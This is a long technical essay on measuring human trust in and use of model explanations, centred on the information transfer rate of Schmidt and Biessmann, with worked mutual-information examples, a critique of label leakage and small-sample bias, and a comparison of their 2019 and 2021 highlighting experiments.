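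The fact-checking study made outside information unusually easy to reach. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict in the same window, and 64% of them opened both for every claim. Warren and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies in which only 10–28% of people clicked links to sources. Easy access probably contributed to the high sensitivity, but all three groups had it, so measuring its effect would require another group without the documents.

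Some people also seem to have relied on the explanations instead of checking every document. In the groups with explanations, 55–57% of people opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without one. This did not clearly increase false trust, perhaps because the explanations quoted the relevant passages. Less checking could be a problem if an explanation left out the passage that contradicted the verdict.

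Highlighting words in a one-sentence film review saves people little effort, because they can read the whole sentence in a few seconds. Highlighting could do more to reduce false trust in a long document, where it can direct people to the passage they need to check.

### How many outputs should be wrong

Researchers usually include many more errors than a good system would make, because otherwise they would need far more judgements to measure trust in wrong outputs. If a model is wrong 2% of the time, 100 random outputs include only about two errors. But a large share of errors can make people more suspicious than they would be in normal use.

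*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that the best criterion depends on the costs and benefits of each outcome. It also depends on how common errors are. A person who wants to minimise the expected cost should accept an output when the evidence is at least $\beta$ times as likely for a right output as for a wrong one:

$$\beta=\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{\text{cost of accepting a wrong output}}{\text{cost of rejecting a right one}}$$

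In the exam-answer test, half of the answers were wrong and either kind of mistake cost 25 cents, so $\beta$ was 1 and the best criterion was zero. All five groups had a negative criterion, which means they accepted answers somewhat too readily to maximize their bonus.

If only 10% of outputs are wrong and the two kinds of error are still equally bad, $\beta$ is 1/9. The best criterion is $\ln\beta/d'$, which is about −4.4 for someone with a sensitivity of 0.5. That person should accept almost every output, and their false trust rate would be close to 100%. They would be right about 90% of the time, and rejecting more outputs would make them less accurate. If accepting a wrong output were nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, $\beta$ would be 1 again and they should be as cautious as in the exam test.

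A false trust rate from a test with 50% errors is therefore a poor guide to how often people will accept mistakes from a system that rarely makes them. Sensitivity should carry over better. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this idea on language models judging whether texts were AI-generated. Changing the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80% moved the criterion by 1.19 on average but changed sensitivity by only 0.14. People might behave differently, because someone who has not seen an error for hours may stop checking carefully, which would lower their sensitivity too.

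The order of errors can also affect trust ratings. Chen and colleagues made the first five labels in every condition correct so that early mistakes would not make people distrust the model. This may have encouraged people to accept the wrong labels later. If several errors had come at the start, the study might have measured less false trust in the same explanations.

### Ratings and behaviour

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. A rating measures trust, while an accept-or-reject choice is closer to measuring reliance. *Is That Clear?* notes that features of a task can change reliance without changing reported trust. Encouraging people to deliberate can reduce overreliance, though they rate the experience less favourably. A researcher who collected only ratings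 could therefore reject an explanation that prevents mistakes.

The fact-checking study leaves it unclear how closely trust and reliance are related. Across all participants, those who reported more trust used the model's verdicts more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Yet the paper reports a negative correlation within each of the three groups. Both results could hold only if the groups differed greatly in trust and reliance. Warren and colleagues found no significant differences in either, so one of the signs is probably an error.

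Helpfulness ratings were a poor guide to explanation quality in the exam-answer test. People rated one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other kind, but the group that saw them had the highest false trust rate.

### Bad explanations and good-looking mistakes

An explanation can lower false trust simply by being bad. In 43.5% of cases in the exam-answer test, people said the full trace had not helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They accepted 22% of wrong answers and 53% of right ones in those cases, compared with 84% and 89% when they found the trace helpful. Sensitivity was about 0.8 for the unhelpful traces and 0.2 for the helpful ones.

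One possible reason is that the model writes more confused traces when it is struggling, so a confusing trace is a useful warning. Answers were wrong somewhat more often when people found the trace unhelpful (56%) than when they found it helpful (45%). But people said whether the trace had helped after judging the answer, and someone who had already rejected the answer might say the trace hadn't helped. Both explanations fit these figures.

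A placebo explanation, like the unrelated map in the later husky and wolf test, would help show whether an explanation's content matters. It could be text of the same length and style with no information about whether the output is right. If people reject just as many wrong outputs with the placebo, the real explanation's content isn't helping them reject those outputs. Mishra and colleagues mention earlier work in which explanations without useful content increased trust, so a placebo could also show whether explanations persuade people regardless of the reasons given.

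A low false trust rate does not show that explanations are faithful, either. LIME traced the positive label of the "Pretty much sucks" review mainly to "funny" and "moment". Suppose the correct label is negative. "Funny" is a sensible reason to call a review positive, so a person who sees LIME's explanation may accept the mistake. More people would reject the label if an unfaithful explanation highlighted "sucks", because that word is a poor reason to call a review positive. The unfaithful explanation would then have the lower false trust rate, even though it omits the words that caused the error.

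## How the information transfer rate is computed

The information transfer rate combines how closely people's labels match a model's predictions with how quickly people give those labels. It needs no known-wrong outputs. A false trust rate doesn't measure time, so someone who spots a mistake after two minutes scores the same as someone who spots it in five seconds.

### Mutual information from a 2-by-2 table

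Suppose a classifier and a person each sort the same 100 film reviews into positive and negative, and they agree on 80 of them.

| | Person: positive | Person: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Model: positive | 40 | 10 |
| Model: negative | 10 | 40 |

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for two outcomes with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$ is

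$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 bit when both outcomes are equally likely and zero when one is certain. The model in the table calls half of the reviews positive, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each prediction. Once we know the person chose "positive", there is an 80% chance the model did too, and the entropy falls to 0.722 bits. It falls by the same amount if the person chose "negative". The person's label therefore removes 0.278 bits of uncertainty about the prediction, and this reduction is the mutual information.

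Schmidt and Biessmann use an equivalent formula that works directly from the cells of the table:

$$I=\sum_{h,m}p(h,m)\log_2\frac{p(h,m)}{p(h)\,p(m)}$$

Here $h$ is the human label and $m$ is the model's prediction. The fraction divides the share of reviews in a cell by the share expected if the person and the model had labelled independently, which is 25% for every cell in this table. Each cell where they agree contributes 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25) = 0.271 bits, and each cell where they disagree contributes 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25) = −0.132 bits. The four cells again add up to 0.278 bits.

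Percentage agreement is easier to compute, but it can be misleadingly high. If the model calls 90 of the 100 reviews positive, a person who answers "positive" every time without reading agrees with it 90% of the time. The mutual information in this case is zero, because the person's answer is the same whatever the model predicts.

Two people can also agree with the model equally often and still transmit different amounts of information. This person also agrees on 80 reviews:

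| | Person: positive | Person: negative |
|---|---|---|
| Model: positive | 50 | 0 |
| Model: negative | 20 | 30 |

The mutual information is now 0.396 bits instead of 0.278. Whenever this person answers "negative", the model's prediction is always negative, which outweighs the lower reliability of the "positive" answers.

### From bits to bits per second

Schmidt and Biessmann start from three propositions. The first is that the quality of an explanation method should not depend on the task or the model. Because some tasks and models are easier to explain than others, they take this to mean that a comparison of methods must keep both constant. The second is that a quality score should capture intuitive understanding, and the third is that faster and more accurate decisions indicate such understanding. Their measure depends most on the third, which they assume without testing. A decision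 counts as accurate here if it matches the model's prediction, even if the prediction is wrong.

The information transfer rate follows directly:

$$\text{ITR}=\frac{I(\text{human labels};\ \text{model predictions})}{t}$$

The average response time $t$ is in seconds, so the rate is in bits per second. If the person in the first table took 8 seconds per review, the rate would be 0.278/8 = 0.035 bit/s, and giving the same labels in 4 seconds would double the rate. A method's score is how much it increases this rate compared with doing the same task without explanations. People never decide whether to accept a prediction, so the rate measures agreement with the model rather than reliance on it, as *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) points out.

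Earlier researchers had recorded speed and accuracy as separate results. Huysmans and colleagues, in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), had people solve problems using decision tables, trees or rules. People using tables were the fastest, most accurate and most confident in their answers. In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues tested how well and how quickly students could work with a model's rules. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) reports a similar quiz in which 70 undergraduates used small rule models to make predictions. Schmidt and Biessmann wanted a test that untrained crowd workers could do, so they used explanations that people can understand at a glance.

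Separate results for speed and agreement are enough to compare two methods when one is better on both. When one is faster and the other produces more agreement, the formula determines how much speed makes up for lower agreement. For example, suppose people match the model on 90% of reviews in 10 seconds each with one method, and on 80% in 5 seconds each with another. If the model's predictions and people's errors are evenly balanced between the classes, the rates are 0.053 and 0.056 bit/s, so the faster method scores slightly higher.

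### The bit rate of brain-computer interfaces

Engineers who build brain-computer interfaces face the same trade-off. With a P300 speller, a person looks at a grid of characters while groups of them flash, and software infers the intended character from the brain's responses. Because the signal is noisy, the software has to average over several flashes. More flashes make each choice more accurate but slower. *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* (Speier, Arnold and Pouratian, 2013) explains that researchers like an information transfer rate because it combines speed and accuracy in one number.

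The standard formula comes from Wolpaw and colleagues. In terms of the entropy $H$ defined above, it is

$$\text{ITR}=\frac{\log_2 N-H(P)-(1-P)\log_2(N-1)}{T}$$

$N$ is the number of possible choices, $P$ is the accuracy and $T$ is the time per choice. *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* gives a maximum of 0.83 bit/s for a system in which a person picks one of ten targets every 4 seconds without error. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* shows that the formula is still in use.

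Wolpaw's formula is a special case of mutual information, as *Information Bottleneck as Optimisation Method for SSVEP-Based BCI* notes. It assumes that all choices are equally likely and equally accurate, and that errors fall evenly on the wrong choices. These assumptions greatly reduce the amount of data needed. A full table for a 36-character speller has 1,296 cells, and most experiments are too short to fill it. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* therefore recommends full mutual information when researchers expect a substantial bias, and Wolpaw's formula otherwise. Schmidt and Biessmann used the full version, which suits their tasks because the table has only four cells for film reviews and 81 for nine book categories.

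Wolpaw's rate can also be higher for someone who makes mistakes. Suppose two people each type the same ten characters in ten minutes on a 36-character grid. One makes no mistakes, and the other makes three and fixes each with a backspace and a second attempt. The second person makes 16 choices, 13 of them correct, and scores 5.6 bits per minute against 5.2 for the first, although both produced the same text in the same time. Speier and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. The problem does not arise in a labelling task where people give one answer per text and cannot correct it.

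### The 2019 experiment

Schmidt and Biessmann ran their experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. In one task, workers labelled 1,024 film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. The set had 128 reviews for each rating from one to four stars, which counted as negative, and from seven to ten stars, which counted as positive. In the other task, workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories.

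Each task had its own logistic regression model. Both models used the words in the text as input, leaving out very common ones such as "the", and gave more weight to words that were frequent in that text but rare elsewhere. On test data, the review model was right 87% of the time and the book model 86%.

Nine different workers labelled each text. For each label, the software randomly showed the worker the plain text, the text with words highlighted by LIME, or the text with words highlighted by COVAR, a simpler method. Each text therefore appeared about three times in each condition, so easier texts in one condition are unlikely to explain the results. The reviews received about 9,200 labels, or roughly 3,000 per condition.

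The number of highlighted words was always three. Schmidt and Biessmann discarded texts in which a repeated word would have led to more, and controlled for text length. The text stayed hidden until the worker clicked a start button, which also started the timer.

The instructions asked workers for the correct category or sentiment. Unlike people in a test of simulatability, the workers were not trying to predict a model's output, and they did not see one. A higher rate with highlights means the highlighted words moved workers' own answers closer to the model's, made workers answer faster, or both.

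### How COVAR picks words

COVAR scores a word by its covariance with the model's predictions, which is positive when the word appears disproportionately often in texts that the model assigns to a class. Suppose the model calls half of all reviews positive, and that "superb" appears in 10% of reviews, 90% of which the model calls positive. If we count only whether the word is present, its covariance with a positive prediction is

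$$0.10\times0.90-0.10\times0.50=0.04$$

"Film" might appear in 60% of reviews, half of them predicted positive, so its covariance is zero. "Luminous" might appear in only one review in a thousand, but always in one that the model calls positive. Its covariance is 0.0005, so COVAR ranks it far below "superb", even though "luminous" is a more reliable sign of a positive prediction. COVAR therefore tends to pick common words that clearly lean towards one class.

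Schmidt and Biessmann write the calculation for class $k$ as

$$a_k=X^\top\hat{y}_k$$

$X$ has one row for each held-out text and one column for each word, and $\hat{y}_k$ contains the model's predictions for class $k$. This is proportional to a covariance only if the averages are subtracted first. Otherwise, "film" could score higher than "superb" because it appears more often.

To explain one review, COVAR multiplies each word's score for the predicted class by the word's value in that review, then highlights the three words with the highest results. The scores in $a_k$ are the same for every review, so COVAR calculates them only once. An explanation then took 0.014 seconds, compared with 0.750 seconds for LIME, which has to query the model 2,500 times.

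A logistic regression has a weight for each word, but highlighting the words with the largest weights can mislead, because suppressor variables can have large weights too. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example in which the best linear classifier gives a suppressor twice the weight of the only informative measurement, which raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class from 0.83 to 0.92. The paper's remedy is the covariance pattern, which gives that suppressor a score of zero. COVAR applies the covariance pattern to words.

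Schmidt and Biessmann point out that COVAR is a special case of a method that also works for non-linear models. *The Feature Importance Ranking Measure* (2009) introduced that method and lists as an advantage its ability to identify features the model does not explicitly contain. Likewise, COVAR can give "performance" a high score if it often appears in the same reviews as "superb", even if the model gives it a weight of zero. LIME would give "performance" a weight close to zero, because deleting the word barely changes the output.

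### The rates with and without highlights

The table gives the averages for both tasks. The last column uses the true labels instead of the model's predictions, so it measures how quickly people supply correct information.

| Task and condition | Accuracy | Time | ITR with predictions (bit/s) | ITR with true labels (bit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, no highlights | 78.01% | 8.91 s | 0.020 | 0.028 |
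| Reviews, LIME | 81.72% | 7.18 s | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| Reviews, COVAR | 84.52% | 6.66 s | 0.072 | 0.060 |
| Books, no highlights | 61.67% | 8.67 s | 0.156 | 0.165 |
| Books, LIME | 64.50% | 8.10 s | 0.179 | 0.187 |
| Books, COVAR | 65.87% | 8.12 s | 0.189 | 0.197 |

COVAR had the highest rate on both tasks. The differences in accuracy and time between conditions were statistically significant, but Schmidt and Biessmann do not report margins of error for the rates. A rough calculation that treats every label as independent gives a margin of about 0.003 for the true-label rate on reviews without highlights and 0.005 with COVAR. The actual margins are probably wider because one worker could label many reviews, but the gap between 0.028 and 0.060 is much too large to be due to chance.

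The rates are much higher for books than for reviews, although people made more mistakes on books. A choice between two equally likely review classes can convey at most 1 bit, while a choice among nine equally likely book classes can convey up to 3.17 bits. A book label that is right 62% of the time conveys more information than a review label that is right 78% of the time. A method's score therefore has to be the increase in the rate within a task.

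Absolute and relative increases in the information transfer rate can give different impressions. LIME added nearly the same amount on books (0.023 bit/s) and reviews (0.025 bit/s), but the relative gains were 15% and 125% because the starting rate on reviews was much lower. Schmidt and Biessmann report relative gains, which for COVAR are 21% on books and 260% on reviews.

The results for books also differ widely between categories, which the averages don't show. In the hardest category, COVAR raised accuracy from 39.87% to 54.90% and cut the average time from 11.44 to 9.24 seconds. It improved accuracy in all nine categories. The paper claims that explanations in general did so too, but in its own results LIME lowered accuracy in one category, from 85.33% to 83.75%.

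In a separate experiment on the book task, workers saw three words highlighted at random. Their information transfer rate was 4.5% lower than without highlights. This small difference may not be real, but it makes it unlikely that highlighting just any words speeds people up. The film review task, where the gains from highlighting were much larger, had no such test.

### How much comes from agreement and how much from speed

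Multiplying the transfer rate by the average time per text gives the bits per text. For reviews, this is 0.020 × 8.91 = 0.178 bits without highlights and 0.072 × 6.66 = 0.480 bits with COVAR. With COVAR, each label therefore carried 2.7 times as much information about the model's prediction, and people gave labels 1.3 times as fast, which together produce the 3.6-fold gain in the rate.

| Comparison with no highlights | Gain from agreement | Gain from speed | Total gain |
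|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, LIME | × 1.81 | × 1.24 | × 2.25 |
| Reviews, COVAR | × 2.69 | × 1.34 | × 3.60 |
| Books, LIME | × 1.07 | × 1.07 | × 1.15 |
| Books, COVAR | × 1.13 | × 1.07 | × 1.21 |

The published rates have only three decimal places, so the 2.69 could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 2.8. Across that range, most of COVAR's gain on reviews came from closer agreement with the model. On books, the two methods saved almost exactly the same amount of time, and COVAR's lead came entirely from closer agreement.

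Schmidt and Biessmann do not report how often people's labels matched the predictions, but this can be estimated from the bits. If the classes and the errors were evenly balanced, 0.178 bits would mean the two agreed on 74% of reviews, LIME's 0.323 bits on 82%, and COVAR's 0.480 bits on 88%.

### Recomputing the true-label rates

Readers can check the true-label rates for reviews using the published accuracies and times. Half of the reviews are positive, so if people are equally accurate on both classes, the mutual information per review is $1-H(p)$, where $p$ is their accuracy. Wolpaw's formula gives the same result for two choices. An accuracy of 78.01% gives 0.240 bits, and dividing by 8.91 seconds gives 0.027 bit/s. With COVAR, 84.52% gives 0.378 bits, and dividing by 6.66 seconds gives 0.057 bit/s.

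Both results are slightly below the reported rates of 0.028 and 0.060. The reason is that people were not equally accurate on both classes. Without highlights, they labelled 87% of positive reviews correctly but only about 69% of negative ones. With COVAR, the figures were 92% and 77%. As in the second 2-by-2 table, uneven errors leave more information in the labels than even ones would at the same overall accuracy. Taking this into account closes almost all of the gap:

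| Condition | Equal accuracy assumed | Separate accuracies | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| LIME | 0.044 | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| COVAR | 0.057 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

The shortcut is much less accurate for books. Wolpaw's formula with nine choices, an accuracy of 61.67% and a time of 8.67 seconds gives 0.122 bit/s, compared with the reported 0.165. Accuracy ranged from about 40% in the hardest categories to 87% in the easiest, and people probably confused some pairs of categories more than others. When mistakes follow a pattern, even a wrong label provides some information about the right one, and the formula doesn't count that information.

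### Why 6.5 points of accuracy can double the rate

COVAR raised accuracy on reviews by only 6.5 percentage points, yet it more than doubled the true-label rate. Part of the increase comes from speed, which accounts for a factor of 1.34. The rest comes from the way bits depend on accuracy:

| Accuracy on two equally likely classes | Bits per label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
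| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 100% | 1 |

Guessing is right half the time and conveys nothing, so what matters is the distance from 50%. For moderate accuracies, the number of bits grows roughly with the square of that distance:

$$1-H(p)\approx\frac{2}{\ln 2}\left(p-\tfrac12\right)^2$$

People's accuracy was 28.0 percentage points above guessing without highlights and 34.5 points above it with COVAR. The second margin is 1.232 times the first, and squaring that ratio gives an estimated 52% increase in bits. The exact increase is 58%, because the number of bits rises faster than the square of the margin. Multiplying 1.58 by the speed factor of 1.34 gives an information transfer rate 2.1 times as high with COVAR as without highlights.

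Schmidt and Biessmann describe this as more than doubling productivity. Measured in correct labels, though, productivity rises by 45% at these speeds and accuracies, from about 315 an hour per worker without highlights to 457 with COVAR.

Counting in bits makes more sense when the manager combines several people's labels by majority vote. If people's mistakes are independent, five labels without highlights give the right answer 92.6% of the time and take 45 seconds of work in total. Three labels with COVAR give the right answer 93.6% of the time and take 20 seconds, which is less than half as much work for about the same reliability. But people who see the same misleading highlights may well make the same mistake, and a majority vote would then correct fewer errors than it would if their mistakes were independent.

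## What the information transfer rate cannot tell apart

The workers in the 2019 experiment had to choose the correct sentiment or book category without seeing the model's predictions. Schmidt and Biessmann take a higher rate with highlights as a sign that people understand the model's decisions better. But the rate can rise without anyone learning how the model works. It rises if highlights help people read the text, because people who make fewer mistakes agree more often with any model that is usually right. It also rises if the highlighted words reveal the model's answer to someone who skips the text.

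### Agreeing with the model and being right

Suppose the model and three people each label 80% of a balanced set of film reviews correctly. The first person's mistakes are independent of the model's, the second shares half of the model's mistakes, and the third shares all of them.

| Person | Agreement with model | Mutual information (bits) | Mutual information given the true label (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
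| Unrelated mistakes | 68% | 0.096 | 0 |
| Half of the mistakes shared | 80% | 0.278 | 0.087 |
| All mistakes shared | 100% | 1 | 0.722 |

The last column is the average of the mutual information for the truly positive reviews and that for the truly negative ones. It is zero for the first person because, once we know whether a review is positive, this person's label provides no further information about the model's prediction. If highlights raised this person's accuracy to 90% but left the mistakes unrelated to the model's, ordinary mutual information would rise from 0.096 to 0.173 bits and the conditional figure would stay at zero.

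Schmidt and Biessmann do not report the conditional figure, but it must be at least the information about the predictions minus the information about the true labels. For reviews with COVAR highlights, that is 0.480 − 0.400 = 0.08 bits per label, so people's mistakes did overlap with the model's. Some overlap is likely without any explanation, because some reviews are hard for everyone. It would be useful to compare the conditional figures with and without highlights, but for plain text the same subtraction gives a negative number, which is not a useful lower bound.

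Hase and Bansal dealt with the problem by testing people on equal numbers of items the model got right and wrong, so a person who always gave the true label would predict the model correctly only half the time. Under this design, LIME had no clear effect on text. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but this result is a reason to doubt that the large gains of 2019 came from people understanding the model.

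### Explanations that give away the label

Conditioning on the true label does not help when the explanation reveals the prediction, a problem called label leakage. For example, a worker who sees "superb", "wonderful" and "best" highlighted can infer the model's prediction without using the rest of the text. If the worker copies that prediction, their answers will also share the model's mistakes.

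*Don't be fooled* (2023) examines leakage in class-dependent methods, which score features by their support for one chosen class. Suppose a review praises the acting and complains about the plot, and the model gives it a 55% chance of being positive. A class-dependent method may highlight only the praise, and anyone who sees just those words will be far more certain than the model was that the review is positive. The paper detects this leakage by checking whether a second model predicts the label better from the selected features than from all of them. It did for class-dependent methods, but not for methods that select features to preserve the model's probabilities for every class. COVAR is class-dependent because it ranks words by their scores for the predicted class.

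Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction for explanations written in ordinary language. A language model plays the observer and predicts another model's output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. The researchers calculate how much the explanation improves on the input alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and average the two:

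$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac12\,(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}}+\text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

Suppose 80 out of 100 explanations leak. For those 80, the observer is right 60 times from the input alone and 80 times with the explanation, a gain of 25 percentage points. For the other 20, it is right 12 times from the input alone and 10 times with the explanation, a loss of 10 points. The overall gain is 18 points, but the leakage-adjusted score, which is the unweighted average of the two changes, is 7.5.

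The adjustment made a large difference on a set of commonsense questions. The observer predicted 92.3% of outputs using explanations that a model wrote to fit its own answer, and 90.1% using explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and people's scored 14.7, each give or take about 4 points.

However, the correction is only partial, because an explanation that just repeats the answer still raises the leaking group's score whenever the observer would have been wrong without it. Suppose the observer is right 75% of the time from the question alone, and an explainer repeats the answer nine times out of ten and otherwise leaves the explanation blank. Ignoring lucky guesses, the gain is 25 points in the leaking group and zero in the other, which average to a score of 12.5, not far below that of people's explanations. Weighting the groups equally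 also lets a few examples have a large effect on the score. In a second dataset, about 97% of people's explanations leaked the answer, so the other 3% determined half of the score.

Three of the researchers took the observer's role on 600 examples. They agreed with the language model 78% of the time about whether an explanation leaked, but their scores for individual examples correlated at only 0.29 with the language model's. Hase and colleagues do not consider leakage bad in itself, since good explanations usually leak. The strongest predictor of crowd workers' ratings was whether an explanation gave away the answer, so they seem to like leakage.

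The same idea would work for the information transfer rate with another group of workers who saw only the three highlighted words. The 2019 experiment had no such group. If this group's labels matched the model's predictions as often as the labels of workers who also saw the text, the words alone would be enough to reveal the predictions.

### Opposite answers, small samples and fast guesses

Mutual information does not depend on which label is which. A person who agrees with the model on 20% of a balanced set of reviews transmits 0.278 bits per label, the same as one who agrees on 80%, because either person's answers make the model's prediction equally easy to guess. The documentation for *sklearn.metrics.adjusted_mutual_info_score*, a function in the widely used software library scikit-learn, notes that swapping the names of the classes leaves the score unchanged. This makes sense for comparing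 groupings that have no names. But if highlights misled people and their agreement with the model fell from 60% to 20%, the bits per label would rise almost tenfold. Reporting the percentage agreement next to the rate is enough to catch this.

The estimate is also too high in small samples. Suppose the model calls two of four reviews positive and two negative, and someone labels the same reviews by flipping a coin. The true mutual information is zero, but the coin will match the model on all four reviews or none one time in eight, which gives 1 bit, and will show a weaker accidental pattern half the time, which gives 0.31 bits. On average the coin-flipper scores 0.28 bits per label, about the same as a person who really agrees with the model 80% of the time.

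*Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the size of this bias for larger samples. In bits, with $r$ possible human labels, $s$ possible predictions and $n$ labelled items, it is approximately

$$\frac{(r-1)(s-1)}{2n\ln 2}$$

With two classes and about 3,000 labels per condition, as in the 2019 review task, the bias is a negligible 0.0002 bits. With 50 labels it is 0.014 bits, which matters if people do little better than guessing. The conditional figure is biased in the same way, as *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) points out, and with two true classes its bias is about twice as large.

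Subtracting the formula's value works only if the sample is large for the number of cells in the table. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested this correction on a different problem, where it produced impossible values as low as −3.2 bits when there were too few samples. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* used a more robust method for brain recordings, which is to shuffle one set of labels 100 times, recalculate the mutual information each time and subtract the average. This method slightly underestimates strong relationships, but it would give the coin-flipper a score of about zero.

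Dividing by time creates a different problem, because very different ways of working can have the same rate:

| Agreement with model | Time per review | Bits per label | Rate (bit/s) | Rate with 2 s added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0 s | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| 80% | 9.6 s | 0.278 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| 95% | 24.6 s | 0.714 | 0.029 | 0.027 |

Almost anyone auditing a medical classifier would prefer some of these three methods to others. The last column adds a two-second delay to each review, as a slow page might, and the three previously equal methods now have a clear ranking. A comparison of explanations can therefore depend on interface details unrelated to the explanations.

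*Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (Bhan, Achache and colleagues, 2023) reports speed and accuracy separately. In the study, 100 employees of a consulting firm labelled film texts with words coloured by LIME, SHAP, a method based on attention weights, or a random generator. In one film-genre task, people were faster with SHAP than with random colouring (11.7 seconds against 12.3) but less accurate (80% against 83%). By my calculation, the rates would be 0.024 bit/s with SHAP and 0.028 bit/s with random colouring, and from these alone a reader could not tell that SHAP saved time.

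They showed only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so agreeing with the model and being right were the same thing. Bhan and colleagues also criticised earlier work of this kind for lacking robust statistical analysis.

### The 2021 experiment

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) used the information transfer rate to compare highlighted words with highlighted sentences. The classifier was BERT, and the tasks were to label IMDb reviews as positive or negative and Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. Each participant labelled 50 texts with either no highlights, the most important words highlighted, or the most important sentences highlighted. Word and sentence highlights each covered 10% of the text.

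The paper calculates the rate from true labels instead of predictions, for two reasons. The first is that the classifiers were close to perfect, so predicting the model's output is almost the same task as finding the right answer. The second is that people mostly use explanations while trying to find the right answer themselves. The second reason is good, but the first is weaker because BERT got 8% of IMDb reviews wrong, and those are the reviews that separate people who follow the model from people who judge well.

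The published times are for a whole survey, so the table divides them by 50.

| Task and condition | Accuracy | Time per text | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, no highlights | 0.87 | 42.2 s | 0.009 |
| IMDb, words | 0.80 | 41.7 s | 0.005 |
| IMDb, sentences | 0.84 | 42.1 s | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia, no highlights | 0.62 | 45.8 s | 0.0014 |
| Wikipedia, words | 0.61 | 62.7 s | 0.0007 |
| Wikipedia, sentences | 0.65 | 40.9 s | 0.0018 |

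On IMDb, accuracy differed significantly across the three conditions (p = 0.001) and was highest without highlights. Accuracy was higher with sentence highlights than with word highlights, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons. On Wikipedia, the differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.19). Zafar and colleagues write that sentence highlights increased accuracy significantly there, but their own test does not support this.

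The paper also reports that sentences raised the rate on Wikipedia by more than 150% compared with words. The difference is 0.0011, based on only 12 surveys with words and 15 with sentences. If the published spreads are standard deviations across surveys, the margin of error is about as large as the difference.

Small-sample bias matters here because the researchers calculated mutual information separately for each survey of 50 texts. It accounts for roughly a quarter to a third of the 0.0007 bit/s for words on Wikipedia. Someone who clicked at random through 50 texts at one per second would average about 0.014 bit/s, more than any group in the study. Quality checks would probably catch such a person, who could not be identified from the rate alone.

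### Bits or nats

The paper gives its rates in bits per second but calculates mutual information with a scikit-learn function. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.mutual_info_score*, the function uses natural logarithms, so its results are in nats. One nat is 1.443 bits, and the paper doesn't mention converting them.

The published accuracies and times allow a rough check of whether the rates are in bits or nats. With highlighted words on IMDb, an accuracy of 80% would give 0.0067 bits or 0.0046 nats per second, and the reported 0.005 is closer to the figure in nats. With sentences, the estimates are 0.0087 bits or 0.0060 nats per second, and the reported 0.009 is closer to the figure in bits. Uneven errors, differences between participants and small-sample bias can all raise a rate above these estimates, while fewer things would lower it. Nats therefore seem more likely, but the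 check is inconclusive.

The unit doesn't affect comparisons within the study, but it does affect comparisons with the 2019 rates. If the 0.009 is in nats per second, it equals 0.013 bit/s, which is still less than half of the 0.028 bit/s that people achieved without highlights in 2019. The 2021 rate is lower mainly because people took nearly five times as long per review.

### Why highlights helped in 2019 and not in 2021

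Highlighted words had raised accuracy on IMDb reviews in 2019, by up to 6.5 points, and they lowered it by 7 points in 2021. Schmidt and Biessmann worked on both studies, but much else changed:

| | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Logistic regression, 87% accurate | BERT, 92% accurate |
| Highlighted words | Three | 10% of the text |
| Who saw which condition | Random for each label | One condition per survey |
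| Accuracy without highlights | 78% | 87% |
| Time without highlights | 8.9 s | 42.2 s |
| Labels collected | About 9,200 | 2,150 |
| Marketplace | Mechanical Turk | Toloka |

Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights help people on difficult tasks and hinder them on easy ones. Accuracy without highlights fits this idea, since participants in the 2019 study had more room to improve. But both studies used IMDb reviews, so the difference in difficulty must have come partly from how people worked.

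Time per review may be the best clue. The 2019 reviews had 400 to 1,000 characters, or very roughly 125 words, which is too many to read carefully in nine seconds. Those workers were skimming, and they could use three well-chosen words to decide where to look or what to answer. People who spend 42 seconds on a review need such help less. Also, 10% of an average-length review in the 2021 dataset is about 23 scattered words, which may distract readers more than help them.

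The Wikipedia results only partly fit this explanation. Every article had at least 500 words, so people must have skimmed those too, but highlighting slowed them down and did not improve their accuracy. An experiment that showed the same reviews with either three words or 10% of the words highlighted, under two time limits, could distinguish between these explanations.

### Information measures without a stopwatch

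Zhu and Rudzicz (2023) measure the information in explanations without timing anyone. In *Measuring Information in Text Explanations*, they treat an explanation as a channel and estimate how much information it carries about the input, which they call relevance, and about the label, which they call informativeness.

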